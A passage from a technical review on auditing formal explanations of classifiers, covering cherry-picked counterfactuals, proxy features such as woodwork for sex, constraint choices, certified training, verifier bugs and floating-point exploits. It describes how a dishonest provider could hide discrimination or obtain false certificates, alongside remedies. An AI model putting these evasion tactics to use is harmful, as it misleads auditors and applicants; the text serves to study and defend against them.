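The distance is calculated after scaling all features from 0 to 1. The candidate that mentions gender ranks first by number of changes, but the other ranks first by distance. Both criteria are standard, so a provider that wants to avoid mentioning gender can say that it uses distance.

The researchers considered three levels of access for the auditor. With full access, the auditor has the provider's code, model, ranking criterion and random seeds, and can rerun everything. They tested full access on census income data, using a random forest and ten runs of the counterfactual tool DiCE for each person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could detect the manipulation within the first ten cases. When it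 claimed to rank them by the number of changes, the auditor could not detect the manipulation in those ten cases, because the explanations the provider chose tied with the best ones. The auditor could detect it in eight of the first 100 cases.

An auditor with partial access lacks some information, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues made 100 pairs of runs with different seeds. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted run needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one in 25 of the pairs. An auditor who sees only one run therefore can't infer much from how good its explanations look.

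At the lowest level, the auditor has only the explanations. The paper proves that cherry-picking is undetectable in this case if there are no limits on the possible models, methods and criteria. The auditor can sometimes detect misreporting if the provider says what type of model it uses. Suppose the explanations imply that the bank approves women only if their income is above €50,000 and men only if their income is at or below that amount. No linear model of income and gender can make these decisions, so a provider that claims to use one must be misreporting something.

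Even if a rerun reproduces the explanation exactly, it shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried other seeds or methods and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend setting the procedure in advance, ideally through standards for each industry.

These experiments measure whether an auditor can detect the selection of explanations, which is harder than detecting the discrimination. An auditor with full access can change the entry for sex in each record and see whether the decision changes, without relying on the provider's explanations. For decision trees, there is also a complete remedy, because Audemard and colleagues showed how to compute in polynomial time every minimal set of features whose change could reverse a decision. The experimental results are more worrying for applicants and journalists, who usually have only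 the explanations.

### Reasons that later facts overturn

A provider can also exploit the timing of an explanation. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, considers a bank that approves a loan because the applicant has a stable income and low debt. A recent default then comes to light and overturns the approval, but a verified guarantor restores it.

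An ordinary sufficient reason for the original approval would have to include the absence of a recent default. In Li's setting, the record contains only disclosed facts, so a record that doesn't mention a default doesn't prove there wasn't one. The explanation "stable income and low debt" can be accurate when the bank gives it and fail the next day if someone discloses a default.

Li therefore looks for a robust core, a set of facts that settles the decision whatever else emerges. Let $A(s)$ be the decision when the disclosed facts are $s$, and let $t$ contain every fact that could come to light. A set $X$ is a robust core if

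$$A(s) = A(t) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ with } X \subseteq s \subseteq t$$

If $t$ contains all four facts in the example, the smallest robust core is stable income, low debt and a guarantor. A default makes no difference once those three are established.

Finding such a core can be very hard:

| Decision | Checking a proposed core | Deciding whether a core of a given size or smaller exists |
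|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Approval | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

For an approval, one damaging set of later facts can refute a proposed core, but confirming the core may require ruling out every such set. With 30 facts still to come, there are about a billion combinations. Finding a small core also requires searching over possible cores, which is why the last entry belongs to a harder class. These results assume that the auditor already has an explicit list of the conditions that turn approval on and off, and this list can be exponentially longer than the model.

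Small cases were much easier. Li computed exact cores for decision trees with 6 to 12 yes-or-no features, trained on credit, income and breast-cancer data. The median core had between 1.5 and 4 facts, depending on the tree, and the largest had 5. But in models built to be difficult, the core contained half of the facts.

Whether an explanation counts as a robust core depends on which facts are listed in $t$. If whoever sets up the audit leaves recent defaults off that list, stable income and low debt count as a robust core, even though a default would still overturn the approval.

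## Changing the model so that a true explanation misleads

A provider that picks among sufficient reasons can only show reasons its model has. If every sufficient reason for a decision includes a protected feature, the provider has no harmless one to show. But the provider also builds the model, and it can sometimes build one that makes the same decisions about real people and has only harmless reasons. A verifier will confirm those reasons because they are true of the new model.

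### Four rules that treat real people alike

In a hypothetical country, every school teaches woodwork to boys and needlework to girls. A college knows whether each applicant has good grades ($G$), whether they are male ($M$) and whether they took woodwork ($P$). Sex is a protected feature and woodwork is a permitted one. Since $P$ equals $M$ for every real person, woodwork is a perfect proxy for sex.

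The college wants to admit only men with good grades, and it has four rules that would do this. The table gives each rule's sufficient reasons for a man and a woman who both have good grades.

| Rule | Reasons for admitting the man | Reasons for refusing the woman |
|---|---|---|
| $G \wedge M$ | $\{G, M\}$ | $\{\neg M\}$ |
| $G \wedge P$ | $\{G, P\}$ | $\{\neg P\}$ |
| $G \wedge (M \vee P)$ | $\{G, M\}$ and $\{G, P\}$ | $\{\neg M, \neg P\}$ |
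| $G \wedge M \wedge P$ | $\{G, M, P\}$ | $\{\neg M\}$ and $\{\neg P\}$ |

The rules differ only on men with good grades who took needlework and women with good grades who took woodwork, and no such applicants exist. $G \wedge M$ would admit only the men, $G \wedge P$ only the women, $G \wedge (M \vee P)$ both, and $G \wedge M \wedge P$ neither.

Darwiche and Hirth proved that a decision is biased exactly when every reason for it contains a protected feature. By this test, $G \wedge M$ makes biased decisions about both applicants. With $G \wedge (M \vee P)$, the decision about the man is unbiased because he has the reason $\{G, P\}$, but the decision about the woman is biased. With $G \wedge M \wedge P$, only the decision about the man is biased. This last model could suit a college that has to explain only its refusals. Everyone it refuses has poor grades or didn't take woodwork, so there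 is always a true reason that leaves out sex.

The rule $G \wedge P$ passes on everyone, and the college doesn't need to select cases or reasons. Changing the entry for sex never changes the rule's decision. If the auditor only wanted to establish this, the college has passed honestly, but if the auditor wanted to establish that women with good grades have the same chance as men with good grades, the college has gamed the explanation, because none of those women get in.

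The college can change the model from $G \wedge M$ to $G \wedge P$ without any special attack, by deleting the column for sex and retraining on its past decisions. The model will then use woodwork in place of sex. As with the off-manifold attacks on importance scores, the provider exploits the fact that real data don't determine how the model treats combinations of features that no real person has. But unlike a manipulated score, which gives a false impression of the model, $\{G, P\}$ describes this model correctly.

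A similar reason appears in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, in a simplified version of the census income data. Two models predict a high income for a married man who works in sales. For both, the only sufficient reason consists of his education, marital status, occupation and the entry "husband" under relationship. The reason omits sex, but "husband" shows that he is male. The absence of sex from a reason is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores sex, though this example doesn't show that either model treats wives differently.

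### When the proxy is imperfect

Now suppose that pupils can choose, and that 90% of boys take woodwork and 90% of girls take needlework. All combinations of sex and subject now exist, so the four rules no longer agree. Among 500 men and 500 women with good grades, they give these results:

| Rule | Men admitted | Women admitted | Does any reason name sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G \wedge M$ | 500 | 0 | Yes |
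| $G \wedge P$ | 450 | 50 | No |
| $G \wedge (M \vee P)$ | 500 | 50 | Yes |
| $G \wedge M \wedge P$ | 450 | 0 | Yes |

Switching from $G \wedge M$ to $G \wedge P$ changes 100 of the 1,000 decisions, so the college has to discriminate a little less to keep sex out of its reasons. $G \wedge P$ still admits 90% of the men and 10% of the women. In general, if the proxy matches sex for a share $q$ of each group, the gap in admission rates is $2q - 1$.

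The proof can't reveal this gap because it describes a function over all possible inputs. Discrimination concerns real people, and the function contains no information about how many women took woodwork.

An auditor can reply that nobody needs the explanations to find the gap. Anyone who knows the applicants' sex, grades and results can see admission rates of 90% and 10%, whatever reasons the college gives. This is a strong reply, because comparing the rates works against all four rules and requires no access to the model.

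Still, a provider can equalise the overall rates too. Suppose again that woodwork is a perfect proxy for sex, so all of the men took it and none of the women did. Half of each sex has good grades, and half has passed an entrance exam, independently of grades. The college judges people who took woodwork on their grades and everyone else on the exam. It admits 50% of men and 50% of women, and sex is not among the reasons it gives. But a man with good grades who failed the exam gets in, while a woman with the same record does not. To find this, the auditor has to compare men and women with the same grades and exam results, which is easy with two features but harder with dozens, because there may be few people who match.

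### Limiting the proof to people who could exist

Another response is to prove the explanation only for feasible inputs. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on inputs that violate a known constraint. For an approval, if $\kappa$ is the constraint and $f$ the classifier, they look for the sufficient reasons of

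$$\kappa \rightarrow f$$

This formula is true for everyone the classifier approves and for every impossible person, so impossible people can't serve as counterexamples. Two classifiers that agree on all feasible inputs therefore get the same reasons.

Constraints can make explanations shorter. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on records of 6,945 patients with head injuries. Without constraints, one patient's prediction had a single reason with four conditions, two of which each ruled out an age band. With the constraint that everyone belongs to exactly one age band, a single condition naming the patient's own band could replace those two.

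*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* extracts constraints automatically by searching the training data for if-then rules without exceptions. On the census income data, these constraints reduced the average size of the smallest reason from 7.5 features to 3.7 for decision lists, and from 7.5 to 3.0 for a type of neural network.

With the constraint $M = P$, however, the college's four rules become indistinguishable. Under each rule, the man's reasons are $\{G, M\}$ and $\{G, P\}$, and the woman's are $\{\neg M\}$ and $\{\neg P\}$. So $G \wedge M$, which uses sex directly, gains the reason $\{G, P\}$. Every decision now has a reason that leaves out sex, which the college can choose to show. Gorji and Rubin recommend keeping only one of any set of reasons that apply to the same feasible people, and they allow that choice to be arbitrary.

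The constraint also gives $G \wedge P$ the reason $\{G, M\}$, although that rule doesn't use the sex feature. Without constraints, a reason containing a protected feature proves that the classifier is biased. That proof fails here because it relies on changing an applicant's sex and nothing else, which produces an applicant who can't exist under the constraint. But $\{G, M\}$ may still be useful to an auditor worried about proxies. If the college has to disclose all the reasons under the constraint, they will reveal that woodwork is a proxy for sex.

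This works only for a perfect proxy. If even a few women took woodwork and a few men took needlework, $M = P$ wouldn't be a valid constraint. Without it, the reasons for $G \wedge P$ would again omit sex.

#### Reasons that cover more people

A constraint can add reasons that hold only through a dependency between features. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) call these reasons superfluous in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. They discard a reason if, among the people the constraint allows, another valid reason covers everyone it covers and more.

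Suppose no women took woodwork but some men took needlework, and the college uses $G \wedge M$. For a man who took woodwork, $\{G, P\}$ is valid because everyone who took woodwork is male. But $\{G, M\}$ also covers the men who took needlework, so the method discards $\{G, P\}$ and the explanation must include sex.

The remedy can eliminate thousands of reasons. In a version of Cooper and Amgoud's example with 20 features, a model bases its decisions only on sex, and a person is male exactly when at least 10 of 19 permitted features are present. A man with all 19 has 92,378 reasons that don't mention sex, one for each set of ten features, and one reason that does. Comparing coverage leaves only the reason that mentions sex.

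If all boys take woodwork and all girls take needlework, though, $\{G, M\}$ and $\{G, P\}$ cover the same people, so neither is eliminated. Cooper and Amgoud's "preferred" explanations include only one of the two, but the definition doesn't specify which.

The comparison also takes a lot of computation. Testing whether a reason is sufficient is coNP-complete, and testing whether any other reason has greater coverage is $\Pi_2^p$-complete, a harder class. Cooper and Amgoud therefore offer a fast version that checks only a sample of records. This in effect treats every record outside the sample as impossible, so a provider who supplies the sample also sets the constraints. Explanations can then contradict each other. For example, a sample with no platypus supports both "it is a mammal because it milks its young" and "it is not a mammal because it lays eggs".

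#### Who supplies the constraints

A verifier that is given a false constraint can accept a false guarantee. Suppose the college uses $G \wedge M$ in the country where 10% of girls take woodwork, but tells the verifier that $M = P$. The verifier will accept $\{G, P\}$ as a reason for admitting a man, even though the college refuses every woman with good grades who took woodwork.

Constraints mined from data carry a similar risk. The rules in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* held for about 99% of unseen records on average, so some had exceptions. One example in the paper uses the rule that every man recorded as "not in family" is separated. The rule is true of the six records shown, but clearly not of men in general, and it lets the explanation leave out marital status.

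The paper's second algorithm is a useful safeguard. It removes the background rules one at a time, checks whether the explanation still holds, and reports the rules that the explanation needs. If the college uses $G \wedge M$ and shows $\{G, P\}$, the algorithm would report that the explanation depends on the rule "everyone who took woodwork is male". The auditor can check that rule against school records, and it also reveals that woodwork is a proxy for being male. But if the college uses $G \wedge P$, the reason $\{G, P\}$ needs no background rule, so the algorithm reports nothing.

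### Choosing how far the proof reaches

When a proof covers only inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, the choice of $\epsilon$ can decide what the explanation contains. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use a classifier with three numeric features that returns 1 when

$$0 < x_1 < 2 \quad\text{and}\quad 4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$$

and 0 otherwise. The input is $(1, 1, 1)$, and the distance is the sum of the changes to the three features.

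| Distance allowed | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ |
| 1 | $\{x_1\}$ |
| 0.4 | Empty set |

With a distance of 1, changing $x_1$ to 0 reverses the decision. If $x_1$ stays at 1, the sum $x_2 + x_3$ can be at most 3, which is below the limit of 4. With a distance of 0.4, the most damaging change lowers $x_1$ to 0.6. Then $4x_1$ is 2.4, still above 2, so no feature needs fixing.

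Over all inputs, an empty reason means that the model gives everyone the same decision, but within a small region it means only that the decision is stable there. If a network implements $G \wedge M$ by treating any entry above 0.5 as a 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05 for each feature, the empty reason is valid for every decision, including the refusal of every woman. The remedy for the loan model that recorded sex as 0 or 1 was to let that entry take both values. This exposes $G \wedge M$ but not $G \wedge P$.

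Huang and Marques-Silva say that $\epsilon$ depends on how much the explanation should cover or how robust the decision should be. Neither criterion determines a single value, so an auditor who lets the provider choose $\epsilon$ may get a reason that is true but almost uninformative.

### Training that shortens explanations

A provider can also keep $\epsilon$ fixed and train the network to be more stable. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced VERIX+ in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with one trained adversarially, meaning that its training included images altered to fool it. Each image has 784 pixels, and $\epsilon$ was 0.05.

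| Training | Accuracy | Correctly classified images with an empty reason | Average pixels in the other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 4% | 177 |
| Adversarial | 92.9% | 52% | 128 |

The averages leave out the images with empty reasons. Counting those as zero pixels, the average falls from about 170 to 61.

Wu and colleagues think the second network has learned which pixels carry the key information. They may be right, but the size of a reason can't confirm it. Boumazouza and colleagues consider a smaller explanation strictly better as long as it is sufficient. This standard makes sense for comparing two explanation methods on one model. If it were used to compare models, the network that refuses every woman would get a perfect score because its reason is empty each time.

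#### Optimising the verifier's bounds

Certified training aims at the proof directly. It adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to improve the bounds that a verifier computes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent leading methods build on interval bound propagation, which works as follows:

1. Replace each input value with an interval that extends $\epsilon$ on either side.
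2. Push the intervals through each layer. If a layer computes $Wz + b$ and its input intervals have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the output intervals have centres $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$. For a ReLU, apply the function to both ends.
3. At the output, compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each rival. If the correct class still wins, the decision is the same throughout the region.

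Training rewards the network for passing this worst-case comparison. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, its output is the score for "admit", and the score for "refuse" is always 0.5. At the input $(1, 1)$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the interval before the ReLU has centre 1 and half-width $2(0.1) + 1(0.1) = 0.3$. The score for "admit" is therefore at least 0.7, which is above 0.5 and proves the decision stable. With weights of 6 and −5, the centre is still 1 but the half-width is 1.1, so the lower bound on the "admit" score is 0 and the proof fails. Both neurons admit this applicant, but certified training would favour the smaller weights.

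A sufficient reason is a set of features, so it changes in jumps and gradient descent can't adjust it directly. Gradient descent can adjust the bounds, which change gradually with the weights, and improving them affects the reasons predictably. If the bounds prove that the decision is constant throughout the region, the empty set is a valid reason. Otherwise, the deletion algorithm tends to free more features when the network is less sensitive to each one.

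None of this depends on whether the decisions are fair. If the training labels are the college's past decisions, certified training will make the refusals of women provably stable.

Certified training can change what a network relies on. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) looked for the most important parts of a proof. They took the intervals that the verifier computes for the neurons just before the output and removed as many neurons as they could while the proof still held. In ordinary networks, the remaining neurons responded to spurious parts of the image. Certified training removed the spurious features but also some meaningful ones. Networks trained with a mixture of adversarial and certified methods kept more of the meaningful features. So shorter reasons can accompany a real change in the model, though it may not be the change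 an auditor wants.

Certified training doesn't make exact proofs easy either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included 60 problems from six image networks trained this way, and describes complete verification, which can in principle settle every query, as a growing bottleneck. The deletion algorithm would need 1,024 such queries to test every pixel of one CIFAR-10 image. When a query times out, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature, so the explanation remains sufficient but may no longer be minimal. Finding a protected feature in it therefore doesn't prove that the model uses that feature.

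No published experiment appears to train a network against exact formal explanations. The closest is *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022), which trains on certified bounds for gradient explanations. On a set of skin images, this considerably improved every measure of the explanations' robustness but lowered accuracy by 5%. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, ordinary training already resisted attacks well, but only the certified method gave a non-trivial guarantee, and it lowered accuracy by 3%. The paper also found the new explanations sparser and more intuitive. That makes them more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the networks relied on better features.

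## Errors in the verifier beneath the explanation

A provider can change its model to produce reasons that are misleading but still true of the new model. If the verifier makes a mistake, the reasons can be false.

A verifier is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. It is complete if it always reaches either a proof or a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it. A false "proved" is harder to catch, because most verifiers give no evidence for it that an outsider could check.

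### How a false "proved" spreads

The deletion algorithm leaves a feature free whenever the verifier finds no counterexample. Greg's college requires the exam ($E$) plus an earlier application ($\neg F$), high grades ($G$) or work experience ($W$). Suppose a bug makes the verifier overlook everyone who failed the exam:

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Verifier's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
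| $E$ | $\neg F, \neg G, W$ | Proved | Counterexample |
| $F$ | $\neg G, W$ | Proved | Counterexample |
| $G$ | $W$ | Proved | Counterexample |
| $W$ | None | Counterexample | Counterexample |

The result is $\{W\}$, which wrongly implies that work experience alone guarantees admission. The college refuses everyone who failed the exam, so every true sufficient reason for Greg's admission includes $E$.

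If only the first answer were wrong, the later queries would find people who failed the exam, so the algorithm would keep all the other features fixed and return $\{\neg F, \neg G, W\}$, which is longer but still omits the exam. A false "proved" on the query that frees sex would remove sex from an explanation in the same way. Darwiche and Hirth's theorem that every sufficient reason for a biased decision contains a protected feature wouldn't help the auditor, because the algorithm's output would no longer be a sufficient reason.

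### Ordinary bugs

Verifiers are complicated programs, and developers usually test them by comparing different verifiers' answers. This fails when one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition in which the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one benchmark. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

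Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with known answers. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else, which left 206 counterexamples that standard attacks don't find. Any verifier that reports a proof on one of these problems has a bug. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of the benchmark in which every problem has a counterexample.

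### The network as mathematics and the network as deployed

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the model that makes the decisions, because computers round. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits of each number. It can store $2^{53}$ and $2^{53}+2$ but not $2^{53}+1$, which it rounds to $2^{53}$. The order of operations therefore changes the answer:

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad\qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

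Each neuron in a network adds up many numbers, in an order that depends on the software library and the chip. The order can change the sum because of rounding. Many networks use the single-precision format, which keeps only 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$, about 17 million, leaves it unchanged.

Most verifiers prove theorems about the mathematical network, which uses exact numbers and is a single function. The deployed network, however, rounds after every step and can be a different function on each machine.

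Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't close this gap. Suppose a verifier tracks an interval that is certain to contain the exact result. If it subtracts first, it gets $[1, 1]$ for the sum above. That is correct for the mathematical network, but a machine that adds first returns 0, which is outside the interval. An attacker can use such differences to build a network that behaves normally in one computing environment and reverses its decisions in another, while the theorem about the mathematical network remains true.

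In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding errors can defeat a verifier even if nobody tampers with the network. They trained image classifiers and adjusted the brightness of pictures until the complete verifier MIPVerify could only just prove the decision stable. They then searched nearby images for one that the deployed network classified differently. They repeated the search for several PyTorch implementations of the same calculation, because each has its own pattern of rounding errors.

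Verifiers also make rounding errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited these errors to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes.

#### How large the errors are in practice

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own, because it calculates with exact fractions. The certifier computes a constant $L$ that limits how fast the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's can change as the input moves. It certifies the decision for every input within a distance $\epsilon$ if, for each rival,

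$$\text{gap} > L\epsilon$$

For three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances researchers normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search among ordinary digital images found none.

Murray then altered the weights so that the rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while the certifier's calculation hardly changed. The digit network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the deployed network classified differently. The same alteration produced 204 false certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 370, or 7.9% of those issued, for one trained on the CIFAR-10 photos. The true numbers may be higher because the search could have missed some.

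Each certificate amounts to an empty sufficient reason, and for those 370 photos that reason does not hold for the deployed network. But in the unaltered networks, ordinary training left the rounding errors far too small to matter, which suggests that exploiting them is mainly a tool for a dishonest provider.

### When the verifier cannot decide

Verifiers that are complete in theory often time out in practice. The standard method keeps undecided features in the explanation, so the reader can't tell whether a feature is there because it matters or because the verifier timed out.

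De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, propose "verifier-optimal" explanations, which report three groups of features:

- **Invariants:** the verifier proved that these can all change together without affecting the decision.
- **Counterfactuals:** the verifier found an input with a different decision when it freed the feature.
- **Unknowns:** the verifier reached no answer.

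The method also lets the unknowns vary while it tests later features. In an example with nine features, the verifier clears the first five, finds a counterexample for the sixth and runs out of time on the seventh. The standard method then fixes the seventh, clears the eighth and runs out of time on the ninth, so it returns features 6, 7 and 9. The new method leaves the seventh free, which allows the verifier to find counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth. Its explanation contains features 6, 7, 8 and 9, with only the seventh marked as unknown.

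De Palma and colleagues compared the methods on networks with three and seven layers, allowing 60 seconds per query. The figures are averages over ten images for the smaller networks and three for the larger ones.

| Network and data | Method | Features in explanation | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, MNIST | Standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
| | Verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
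| 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 150 min |
| | Verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 7 layers, MNIST | Standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 239 min |
| | Verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 425 min |
| | Verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

With the standard method, every feature in every explanation was included because the verifier timed out. The new method is faster because a counterexample ends a query early.

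#### Whether a provider gains from a model that is hard to verify

A provider can exploit timeouts, and how much depends on how the auditor treats features the verifier leaves undecided. If the auditor counts a timeout as a pass, sex drops out of the explanation without proof, which is as bad as the verifier wrongly reporting "proved". If undecided features stay in, sex appears in the explanation, but the provider can blame the time limit. With the standard method, the provider could have used that excuse for every feature in the table's explanations.

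Verifier-optimal explanations weaken the excuse because they separate features that have a counterexample from the rest. They don't remove it, because the counterexample for sex may also have changed some of the unknowns, and those changes may have reversed the decision. An auditor can test this by restoring the applicant's original entry for sex in the counterexample and rerunning the model. If the decision changes back, the model depends on sex for that input.

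The auditor could also treat an undecided protected feature as a failed check. This would give providers a reason to build models that a verifier can analyze, but honest providers with large networks would fail the check too. De Palma and colleagues used networks trained to be provably robust, so the share of undecided features could be larger for a network whose provider wanted the verifier to fail.

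For a single applicant, the auditor can skip the verifier and rerun the model with only the entry for sex changed.

### Verifying the deployed arithmetic

The most direct repair is to include rounding in the proof. Murray's certifier adds an allowance $D$ for the most that rounding could change the gap at any input within the distance $\epsilon$. In outline, the test becomes

$$\text{gap} > L\epsilon + D$$

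If the gap is 2, $L$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, the decision passes the old test because 2 exceeds 1.5, but it fails with an allowance of 0.6. For an ordinary network, $D$ is small, but for the altered networks it was large enough that the certifier rejected every certificate Murray had refuted.

The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It certifies fewer inputs than the exact-arithmetic version, but the drop was small on every model except the CIFAR-10 one. Measuring that network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the drop. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate Python implementation without such a proof.

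The method has only been tried on fully connected networks, and it assumes that the deployed machine follows the standard rounding rules. It also certifies decisions with every feature free, so someone would have to adapt it to queries that fix some features and leave others free.

A stricter approach is to verify the program exactly as it runs, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its best configuration, ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 tasks, running out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved up to 375 but raised between 25 and 121 false alarms, depending on the configuration. PeSCo wrongly confirmed between 10 and 27 properties, the kind of error that makes an explanation false.

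Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating-point numbers by using quantized networks, which store values on a coarse fixed scale. Sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order, provided they stay within the range the computer can store. But quantizing an existing network changes its weights, so, as with compiled networks, the proof is useful only if the provider deploys the quantized version.

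### Proofs that a separate program can check

Another fix is to have the verifier output its proof, so that an auditor only has to trust a small program that checks the proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this ability to Marabou. The proof is a tree in which each branch splits a case in two, for example by whether a neuron is active, and each leaf shows that its case has no counterexample.

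Suppose that in one case the network's structure implies $s \ge 2t$ and $t \ge 1$, and a counterexample would need $s \le 1$. The verifier outputs the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. The checker multiplies the three inequalities by these numbers and adds them to get $0 \ge 1$, which is impossible, so the case contains no counterexample. The checker needs only arithmetic, even though the verifier may have to search for a long time to find the right multipliers.

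The checker can have errors too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) replaces it with one that uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of its core soundness. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), which describes an earlier version of this replacement, acknowledges a trade-off between exact arithmetic and the size of the proofs the checker can handle.

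Producing proofs also slows the verifier, and in the 2022 version the proofs didn't cover the steps that simplify the problem before the main search. Zhou and colleagues point out that each such system works with only one verifier. Even exact checking doesn't guarantee that the theorem holds for the deployed network, because the theorem is about the network's mathematical definition.

An auditor would need few certificates to check a sufficient reason. The final set of free features includes every feature the algorithm freed earlier, so one proof for that set establishes that the reason is sufficient. One counterexample for each remaining feature establishes that the reason is minimal. Greg's reason $\{E, W\}$ needs one proof and two counterexamples. With these, the auditor can confirm the reason without trusting the deletion algorithm or the software that runs it.

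### Machine-checking the explanation algorithm

Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, instead proved the explanation algorithm correct. They wrote the proof in Coq (now called Rocq) and extracted from it a working program whose explanations are guaranteed correct. The approach scaled well in their experiments, but it covers only monotonic classifiers and a somewhat larger family called stable classifiers.

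In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. For example, a bank's loan model is monotonic if a higher income or a longer employment history never turns an approval into a refusal. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes why such models are easy to explain. To test whether some features can vary without changing the decision while the rest stay fixed, the algorithm sets them all to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the decision is the same both times, it is the same for everything in between, so the test needs only two runs of the model instead of a verifier.

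Most neural networks are not monotonic, so the method doesn't apply to them. Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025), in *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, extended the work from single explanations to lists of them, still for monotonic classifiers. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, argues that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the explanation software for bugs. He also sees no improvement since 2019 in computing sufficient reasons for neural networks over all possible inputs.

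Explainers for simpler models also have bugs. Huang and colleagues reported errors in PyXAI, a tool that explains decision trees and forests. In *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers confirmed that the tool had mishandled ties, in which equal numbers of trees vote for each class, and had sometimes returned incorrect explanations as a result. They fixed this, but attributed most of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions.

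The study's example is a model that gives a positive answer if a person is over 5 and either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the study's definition gives one sufficient reason, "age is 25". PyXAI's definition uses the model's conditions instead of the person's exact values, so it gives two: "over 5 and at most 30", and "over 5 and unvaccinated". If vaccination were a protected feature, it would appear in one of PyXAI's reasons but not in the study's reason. A machine-checked proof guarantees only that the software follows the definition its developers chose, so an auditor has to check the definition as well.

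## Models trained to produce their own explanations

A self-explaining model produces an explanation along with each decision, and its developers train it to do both. The most common design has two parts. A selector reads the whole input and picks some of it, and a classifier then decides from the selected part alone. If $e$ is the selector and $g$ is the classifier, the model is

$$f(x) = g(e(x))$$

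In a film review, the selector might pick the word "amazing", from which the classifier concludes that the review is positive.

The classifier can't use anything it doesn't receive, which seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) considers using such models as a yardstick for other explanation methods, but finds that their explanations may not always be faithful.

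The method is vulnerable because the selector sees every feature. Suppose a bank's selector shows the classifier only income for men and only debts for women. The classifier approves anyone whose income it receives and refuses anyone whose debts it receives, whatever the amounts. The bank then lends only to men, yet sex never appears in an explanation. This is label encoding, in which the selector conveys the answer through its choice of features and their values don't matter.

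*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) points out that a powerful enough selector can always work this way. A developer could train such a selector to imitate an existing black box, and the result would look like an interpretable model.

The selected features can also look like sensible evidence. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives the example of a model that judges a text negative because it mentions Iran, but highlights the word "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. A reader who sees only the highlight would think the model had read too much into one word and would miss its prejudice.

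### Why joint training favours a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train the selector and classifier together. Training maximises the average of

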